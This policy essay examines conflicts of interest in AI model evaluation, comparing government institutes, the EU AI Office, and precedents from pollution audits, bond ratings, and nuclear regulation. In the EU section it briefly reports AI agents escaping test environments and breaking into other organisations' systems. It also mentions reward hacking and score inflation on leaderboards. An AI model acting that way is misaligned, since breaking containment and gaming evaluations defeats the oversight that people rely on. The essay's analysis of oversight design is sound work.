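Concerns about ties between officials and companies predate Trump's return to office. Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden, brought in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny and the staff all had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest, similar to the dispute over evaluators' donors.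 The link is indirect, and people who believed in those policies would have pushed for them anyway, but officials should have to disclose such links.

### The September accord

Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk as signatories. Their companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

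Trump called the AI "constitution" "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The state has only a small role in this. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise, and that he would name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry, which would give the companies some say in who watches them. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to do the checking, but it could hardly tell the public about a broken promise while its reports remain private.

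A public promise is better than none because critics can quote it, but a company can also treat it as the most it has to do. For example, OpenAI presented its November pilot as meeting the accord, not Altman's stronger promise.

### The British institute

Britain's institute began as a task force, which Sunak turned into an official body in November 2023, and it survived his party's election defeat in 2024. In January 2025 TIME suggested that this stability might be its main advantage over its American counterpart. But ministers can redirect it too. In February, the new Labour government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

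The institute still relies on companies to grant it access voluntarily. Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the companies with the most powerful models, which could have changed this, but had brought no such law to Parliament by January 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that it would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them, but without a law the companies could refuse again.

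By then the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. One of those was Google's Gemini Ultra. The test found no significant new risks, according to two people who knew about it. The public learned of the test only when TIME reported it.

This case is some evidence that the institute isn't always hiding bad news when it says nothing about a model. But it also means that outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether the institute found a danger, found nothing or never tested the model. Publishing a list of tested models with dates would partly fix this and reveal very little. Even a test that found no danger would not amount to approval, because Irving says the science isn't strong enough to rule out every risk.

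The institute has hired prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In government they have no product to sell, but they may have to judge the work of former colleagues, and some will want to return to those companies.

Political pressure in Britain mostly runs in the same direction as pressure from the companies. The country's AI industry was worth £5.8 billion in 2023, and ministers want it to grow. TIME points out that ministers therefore have a reason not to antagonise the companies, which could invest elsewhere. This gives the institute's staff both political and commercial reasons to keep a bad result quiet. Readers can guess the direction of any bias in the institute's findings, which is no longer true of American findings about Anthropic.

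### The European powers

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can act without a company's consent. It has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or to the source code for the evaluation.

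A company that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the pace of Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, but only about 0.1% of the company's market value on its first day of trading. An order to stop selling a model in Europe might be a stronger deterrent.

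The first cases came from the summer's escapes, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Without the Office's legal power, CAISSI or the British institute could only have asked again.

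Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

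Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their agents escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption might also not apply because it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on another company's servers is plainly outside the laboratory. But the drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, so a court might not accept this argument.

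OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already forbids the evaluator to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the research exemption also covers those models, the most powerful regulator in the field will have no clear authority over internal use, the stage at which the break-in at Hugging Face occurred.

The AI Office is also exposed to political pressure. It is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency, and national governments nominate the commissioners. Both companies under scrutiny are American, so a fine could lead to a trade dispute. If the investigations are delayed until January, the cause may be careful legal work or a reluctance to provoke the US government, and outsiders will have trouble telling which. The Commission could reduce suspicion of political influence by publishing its reasons whenever it closes a case without action.

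### Conflict rules for officials

Officials who test AI models generally work under stricter rules on personal conflicts of interest than private evaluators do. The most severe rules are in the United States, where section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to work personally and substantially on a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job. When one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, AEF-1 required METR to disclose a potential conflict. A CAISI employee in the same position would probably have had to stop working on matters involving Anthropic.

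Federal ethics rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limit has long been $15,000 for matters that involve a particular company. Anthropic's shares could not qualify until they began trading in November 2026. Employees with larger holdings must sell them, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. Those required to sell can usually defer the capital gains tax, which removes one reason to refuse the job.

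**Recusal and waivers.** For a year after leaving a company, a new official should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. This is close to METR's test, except that an agency can decide for the official. The agency can also let the official take part if the government's need for their participation outweighs the concern. For financial interests, the agency can grant a written waiver when it judges the interest too small to affect the official's work. Members of advisory committees can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the conflict.

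Conflict-of-interest waivers make sense in a field with few experts, but they reintroduce the problem of political influence. The person who grants a waiver may have chosen the official and want the appointment to succeed. An administration could waive the rules for a friend and enforce them against a critic, and each decision might look reasonable alone. Publishing every waiver with its reasons would let outsiders compare them.

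**Cooling-off periods.** In the United States, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. But neither rule stops a tester from taking a job at OpenAI the day after leaving CAISI. The hope of that job could affect the tester's work for months before negotiations begin, and section 208 applies only once they do.

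Britain's civil service can delay a departing official's move to a new job or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying, for up to two years after senior officials leave and normally one year for junior staff. EU officials must report a new job that they plan to take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it outright if it relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. On paper, the AI Office therefore has the best protection against testers who hope for a job at a company they oversee.

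Strict rules also keep people out. The few people who know how to test a frontier model have plenty of other offers, and public-sector pay already deters engineers at frontier companies. Many will never join if a later move back to industry might also require permission or a year without work.

Recusal is harder to manage for some jobs than for others. Suppose an institute has 20 testers and hired 12 of them in the past year, four from each of three companies. If each stays out of work on their former employer for a year, the institute still has at least 16 people to test any company's model. This is tolerable, unless its only two biologists came from the same company. A director from Anthropic is a bigger problem, because the director signs off on everything and would have to stay out of work on one of the few companies that matter. It would be sensible to hire testers freely from industry,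 with recusal, and to be stricter about who runs the institute.

For junior staff, a paid ban of perhaps six months on taking industry jobs after they leave seems better than a long one. It would cost the government little and stop a tester from going to work for a company right after evaluating it. The ban could be longer for directors, because there are fewer of them and they make more of the decisions.

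### What a legal power leaves unsolved

If a company can't refuse evaluators access, it can't punish them for a bad report by withholding that access. This removes the worst pressure on private evaluators and on the British and American institutes, and no private contract or conflict policy can do the same.

A regulator that can demand documents still has to know what to ask for. A demand for "all documents on containment" may produce thousands of pages but miss an important log because nobody outside the company knew it existed. The threat of a fine discourages companies from giving false answers more than from interpreting a request narrowly. Regulators also need people who can recognise a problem in the records, and most of those people come from the companies.

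A legal power to demand information may even make some of it harder to get. An engineer might tell a friendly visitor about a worrying result, whereas a formal request goes to the legal department, which will answer only the question asked. This is a reasonable argument for keeping informal contacts alongside the legal power, but a weak one for going without the power, since the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees wary of informal conversations anyway.

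A company could also keep its best model out of Europe. That would protect Europeans from ordinary misuse of the model, but the AI Office might then have no right to examine it, even though an agent that escaped in California could still attack a server in Paris.

And the power is worth nothing if politicians won't use it. A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how these limits combine. Suppose that a public body acts on a hidden danger only if it gets the relevant record, its staff understand the record, and its political leaders let it act. With voluntary access, let the chances be 40%, 60% and 50%:

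0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12

The body acts on 12% of hidden dangers. A legal power that raised its chance of getting access to 90% would increase that figure to 27%, and perfect access would increase it only to 30%. If access stayed voluntary but the body's leaders always let it act, the figure would be 24%, nearly as high as with the legal power alone. With both the legal power and leaders who always let it act, the figure would be 54%, and most of the remaining shortfall would come from a lack of expertise.

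## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

A legal right of access removes only one of the powers a company can have over its evaluator. The company may still choose the evaluator, pay it, and decide whether to rehire it. Other industries have tried removing some of these powers, and researchers tested the effects in an experiment in one Indian state.

### Four powers over an evaluator

A company that can choose among ten evaluators can influence the result before the evaluation begins by picking the one most likely to approve its model. This works even if all ten are honest, because honest evaluators differ in how cautious they are. Paying the evaluator does the most harm when the amount depends on the result, but a flat fee can also do harm if it is too low to cover careful work. If the company also decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator has a reason to consider its chances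 of being rehired while writing the report. Whoever controls access decides whether the evaluator can do the work at all.

A company can hold some of these powers without the others. In the unpaid pilots inside AI companies, the company gives up the power of payment but keeps the other three. By contrast, according to Kalkar and colleagues, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself while the bank pays.

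### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

The scheme's rules included reasonable safeguards. The board certified the auditors, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant,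 cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
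- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old system, where nobody had warned the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

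| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit for airborne dust, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal were actually over the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many dust readings just under the limit.

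Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants that could not hire or dismiss them. This may be the most important result for AI, because it means the false reports came largely from the arrangement rather than from a few bad firms. Replacing the auditors with more honest people might have achieved much less than changing who hired them.

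The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. The improvement came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%. A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the average fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

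The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Tying pay to accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that change took effect, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not assigned at random.

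The experiment removed the plants' powers to select, pay and reappoint their auditors, but it did not test control over access. Plants under both systems were legally required to submit an audit and could be closed if they didn't. About three in ten still submitted none in the first year, and the reform did not noticeably change that share.

### What Gujarat did next

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. By 2019 the board had not introduced independent on-site re-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Money, staffing and opposition from existing auditors may all have contributed. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the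 scheme but made no changes.

India's national auditor, the CAG, later reviewed 26 audit reports from the reformed scheme. Its *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' data and the board's inspections. Only six of the reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those six got the total wrong. None of the reports were public. The CAG did not measure how often auditors lied, so its review does not show that the reform failed. But the missing re-checks were the part of the original design most likely to catch such errors, and the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018.

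The pollution boards that run random-assignment schemes for auditors can have their own conflict of interest. Permits are the largest source of income for several Indian pollution boards, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). A board that closes a plant therefore loses the plant's permit fees. National rules introduced in 2025 may extend random assignment to more of the country, Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports, but they would not address this conflict.

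### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two main agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Comparing the same bonds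 at both agencies rules out a general improvement in companies' finances as the explanation.

The rise also occurred only where the conflict of interest was strongest, among bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. This makes it less likely that S&P became more generous for an unrelated reason.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and interpreted it differently. Agencies that charged issuers came to predict default better and earlier than investor-paid agencies did. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer helps an agency obtain private information, so the higher ratings may have been more accurate.

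This objection is serious because investors want accurate ratings. It doesn't rule out leniency, though, since an agency could get better at telling strong bonds from weak ones and still rate all of them slightly too high. Private information also explains the rise for risky bonds better than the rise for bonds with high fees. AI companies may likewise show more to evaluators they have hired. If so, taking away a company's power to pay its evaluator could reduce what the evaluator sees, unless the law also secures the evaluator's access.

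Issuers can also choose their rating agency. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages could go to another agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which the agencies would charge for ratings up front. This weakened the link between the fee and the result, but banks could still go from one agency to another seeking a better rating.

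### The American audit reforms of 2002

Every public company in the United States must hire an outside accountant to audit its books. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors. This private nonprofit decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, approves its budget.

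The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The sale of such services had been a large part of the problem at Enron. The Act also gave the job of choosing the auditor to a committee of independent directors, so that managers no longer hired the people who checked their accounts. But the committee is still part of the company, which pays the auditor and can keep the same firm for decades, as long as the partner in charge changes every five years. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt that requirement.

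The 2002 reforms still let the company choose, pay and reappoint its auditor, but an auditor that approves bad accounts to please a client now risks its licence. Duflo and colleagues still wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. AI evaluators lack even the threat of losing a licence, since no equivalent of the PCAOB currently inspects their work.

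### Regulators that live on industry fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its review of their products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must also recover most of its budget from the operators and applicants it oversees. In both cases the company pays but cannot choose another regulator or withhold the fee because it dislikes a decision, and the FDA still rejects drugs whose makers have paid.

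The fees that drug companies pay the FDA give the industry more power as a group than they give any single company. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, including target times for its reviews. This lets the industry bargain for faster reviews, though no company can buy an approval this way. Faster reviews get good drugs to patients sooner, but they can also leave less time to notice a danger.

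It is hard to tell how the fees alone have affected the quality of either regulator's decisions, because the whole industry began paying at once. That left no comparison group like the Gujarat plants that stayed under the old system. In the drug programme, the fees also arrived with more staff and new deadlines. Both cases do show that an overseer can take an industry's money for decades without letting each company choose its own examiner.

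### A federal clearinghouse

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar separation for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Much like the Gujarat plants, the companies would lose the power to select, directly pay and renew their auditors all at once.

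But companies would choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees. A company that expected a bad report could stay out, and one that received a bad report might leave, unless customers or the law gave it a reason to stay. The clearinghouse would then have its own conflict of interest, because it would lose income whenever strict auditors drove companies away. Assigning an auditor also doesn't oblige a company to show the auditor any particular information, so access would need a separate rule.

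The Federation chose this design partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore wants the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing the neutral testing itself, which keeps officials further from individual findings. Yet whoever controls accreditation can still reward friendly auditors and exclude awkward ones. A director has already been removed over his ties to Anthropic, and an administration could plausibly do the same to an evaluator.

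### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the industry set up the fund. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and reassign them to a different company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier companies, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

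Koivula and Tlaie take the German inspection body TÜV as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector who also insures the boiler loses money by missing a fault. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to AI companies that pass credible assessments, though they admit that global risks from AI are much harder to insure than boilers.

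With a pooled fund, a company would no longer choose its assessor or pay it directly. It also wouldn't control renewal if the fund decided which assessors moved to which companies. Assessors would still depend on the companies for access. The fund would also create a new problem, since the companies could together cut the money every assessor relied on. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the trust needs topping up and only Meta does so.

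Some industries have reduced evaluators' dependence on company money by adding public money. The US government and the world's vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and committees independent of both funders evaluate the research. An AI fund could adopt the same arrangement without a new law.

### Licensed verifiers and the laws so far

Independent verification organisations are private bodies that a public authority licenses to check AI companies. They have become popular with American legislators, partly because they promise expertise without a large new agency. Kalkar and colleagues list the status of laws on these organisations in October 2026.

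| Measure | Status | Do AI companies have to use a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | No; the state designates verifiers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yes; large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, April 2026 | No; it commissions a study |
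| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced, December 2025 | No; a voluntary licence |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | The draft outlines audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes; very large frontier developers, twice a year |

Their list includes no body that would assign verifiers to companies under the enacted laws. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies, which should at least bar them from holding shares in those companies or large consulting contracts with them. Apart from that, licensing mostly limits which verifiers a company may choose.

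Under Gujarat's old system, auditors held licences and had to change clients after three years, but they still misreported more than a quarter of readings. Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but the qualified ones then compete for customers, and a customer that wants a quick approval will tend to prefer the most lenient auditor. Making audits compulsory can increase the pressure to be lenient, because companies that never wanted scrutiny also have to buy audits.

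Two provisions could make shopping for a verifier more attractive. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification gains some evidentiary support in civil lawsuits, so a favourable report could be worth a lot of money. The federal draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would protect an honest verifier from an angry company, but it would also stop people harmed by a careless verifier's mistake from suing it.

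Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter version. The authors work at organisations in the evaluation business, which would benefit from compulsory funding, but the design deals with more of the problem than the laws do:

1. A licensing body decides which verifiers are qualified for which kind of work.
2. A separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from companies.
3. Verifiers bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and a committee chooses among them. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
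4. The fund pays for completed stages of the plan, whatever the findings.
5. An arbitrator makes binding decisions when the company and the verifier disagree about access.

The verifier may also report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company could not pass by withholding records. Other verifiers, paid from a reserve, would repeat some of the work. In theory, this arrangement removes all four powers.

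It also makes verifiers dependent on the committee. If its members worry mainly about catastrophic risks, bidders will learn to propose tests for those and may neglect discrimination or fraud. If the government behind the licensing body wants its national companies to win, bidders may learn to treat those companies leniently. Fixed terms and published reasons for each award would help, but a public funder with an agenda could influence every evaluation, whereas a company can influence only the evaluations of its own systems.

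The companies could still influence what verifiers are asked to determine. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold may be sensible for emergency powers. But if it governed ordinary oversight, the government would not act on a serious danger that fell below it, even if the verifier who found the danger had been neither chosen nor paid by Anthropic.

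| Proposal | Powers the company loses | Powers it keeps | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Selection, direct payment, renewal | Access; whether to take part | The clearinghouse needs companies to stay; politicians may influence accreditation |
| Pooled industry fund | Selection, direct payment, renewal | Access; the size of future contributions, with its rivals | All assessors depend on the industry's goodwill |
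| Voluntary licences, as in California | None | All four | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
| Compulsory audits, as in Illinois | Whether to have an audit; some financial ties | Probably selection and renewal | The same, with more buyers |
| Kalkar and colleagues' design | All four | The right to object to a verifier | Verifiers try to please a public funder |

### A simulation of evaluator capture

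No country has tried these designs on AI, but they can be explored by computer simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) adds a small simulation of this kind to a study of how to design benchmarks. Six invented AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds while an evaluator publishes their scores and investors, the press and a regulator react. In some runs the companies follow fixed rules, and in others language models make their decisions.

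In the "capture" version, the evaluator becomes a business that depends on the companies it scores. These companies can pay for extra attempts at a benchmark, up to 10 or 12 per round depending on the type of run, and only the best score counts. Paying companies also get an early hint about how the hidden parts of new tests are scored. This can inflate scores even though the evaluator never falsifies anything. If ten equally good versions of a model differ only by luck, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the versions' true level. The researchers had in mind Meta's private testing of 27 variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

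The results were weak and partly contradictory. Across 30 rule-based runs, capture made the market slightly more concentrated in a few companies, though the difference could easily have been chance. In the only two runs with language models, the market became less concentrated. But in both of those runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01, and the share of budgets spent on safety fell slightly.

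The researchers call the difference between the two kinds of run suggestive and present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. This caution is right because they chose the fees, the hints and most of the other rules. The simulation also provides little evidence about whether an evaluator would soften a safety warning, since its evaluator sells leaderboard advantages and issues no warnings. The simulation's most useful idea is that payment can distort results through the rules of the test, and that a check on the evaluator's honesty would miss this distortion.

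### Why AI may turn out differently

The Gujarat reform worked partly because pollution is easy to remeasure. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could repeat the measurement days later with the same kind of equipment. Evaluators of AI often have no agreed limit, and their results depend on choices that experts dispute, such as whether to count successes achieved by reward hacking. If a second team got a different result, nobody could be sure that the first had been lenient.

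This makes the accuracy bonus especially hard to copy. If a fund paid evaluators more when their results agreed with a re-check, they would have a reason to choose conventional methods and avoid reporting a strange new behaviour that the second team might not find. Outside testing should encourage such findings. Kalkar and colleagues' rule of paying for completed work is safer, though it gives less reward for being right.

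Re-checks also deter cheating better when evaluators do many similar jobs. If each audit has a 20% chance of a re-check, a team that audits 15 plants a year has a 96% chance of facing at least one, while an evaluator that examines three AI models a year has a 49% chance. AI evaluations would therefore have to be re-checked more often. The team doing the re-check would also need the same version of the model, which the company might already have changed.

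Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and a group that knows biology may be useless for a cyberattack test, so random assignment might have only two candidates to draw from. New evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know the client takes a lot of work. That would suit AI, but it would also give evaluators and company staff more time to become friends.

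In Gujarat, better reports reduced pollution because the board punished the worst polluters. AI companies seldom face binding action after a bad evaluation, so more honest reports might change their behaviour less. There may also be less dishonesty to remove, since many Gujarat auditors were probably inventing data and nothing suggests that the leading AI evaluators do this. They are more likely to favour the developer slightly on close questions, similar to the shift of a fifth of a category in S&P's ratings.

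Bond ratings are the closer comparison in that respect, since they are also expert judgements about something that may never happen. But thousands of companies issue bonds and some default every year, so researchers can eventually see which agency was right. If an evaluator rates an AI model as low-risk and it causes no disaster, the model may have been safe, or a disaster may have been avoided by luck.

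These differences matter least for tests with fixed answers, such as whether a model's safeguards block a set list of dangerous requests. A second team can repeat such a test on the same model and expect nearly the same result, so a fund that wanted to try random assignment and re-checks on AI could sensibly start with these tests.

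## How the problem differs when the state holds the technology

The early American nuclear programme suggests that conflicts of interest in AI oversight do not come only from private ownership. Until 1954 no American company could own a nuclear reactor. The government owned the reactors and the fuel, kept much of the science secret, and employed or hired most of the people who understood it. Officials could easily enter the plants, but the agency responsible for safety was also the one that most wanted the plants to run.

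### Private and public concentration

A technology is publicly concentrated when the state holds most of the facilities and expertise. American nuclear technology after the Second World War is the clearest example. It can be compared with frontier AI on five points.

| Point | Frontier AI, 2026 | American nuclear technology, 1946–1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge | A few companies | A government commission, its laboratories and its contractors |
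| Who pays | Investors and customers | Taxpayers |
| Who can refuse access | The company, except where a law overrides it | The commission, to anyone without a security clearance |
| What secrecy protects | Trade secrets, and some details that would help attackers | Classified information, mostly about weapons |
| Who can stop the work | The company; regulators in a few places | The president and Congress |

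"Public" here describes who owned and controlled the technology. Private firms employed about seven-eighths of the Manhattan Project's 44,000 wartime workers, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer, 2009). After the war, contractors such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated government-owned weapons plants.

A company can waive a trade secret whenever publicity suits it. An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement with a company risks a lawsuit, while someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. The state is more accountable to the public, at least on paper, because voters can replace a president but not the board of Anthropic.

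### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a government monopoly on atomic energy and a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) is the fullest short account. Its publisher, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the AEC's regulatory work and has some interest in making its predecessor look bad, though the book also defends the AEC on several points.

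Congress let private companies into the nuclear industry in 1954, mostly because it feared losing America's lead in civilian reactors to Britain or the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of that year required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards.

Electricity companies were hesitant to invest in nuclear power, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) courted them with research in its own laboratories, subsidies, and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. An agency trying to attract companies to an industry has a reason to avoid strict rules that might scare them off. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation could kill the technology at birth.

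An early licensing case showed the possible consequences. In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site.

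In June, while the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The commissioners approved a conditional permit on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report. It offered Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a copy only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused.

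Nothing in Walker and Wellock's account suggests that a commissioner stood to profit. The secondary interest was the success of the AEC's own programme, which probably had more influence than a modest shareholding would have. Some of the finished reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

The Joint Committee was a flawed check on the AEC because it also wanted more reactors, and sooner. Two of its members had introduced a bill that year to make the AEC build six pilot plants. But the committee objected strongly to the AEC withholding information from it. In 1957 Congress made the expert panel a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because they were part of a law it badly wanted, which provided up to $500 million of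 government accident insurance per reactor.

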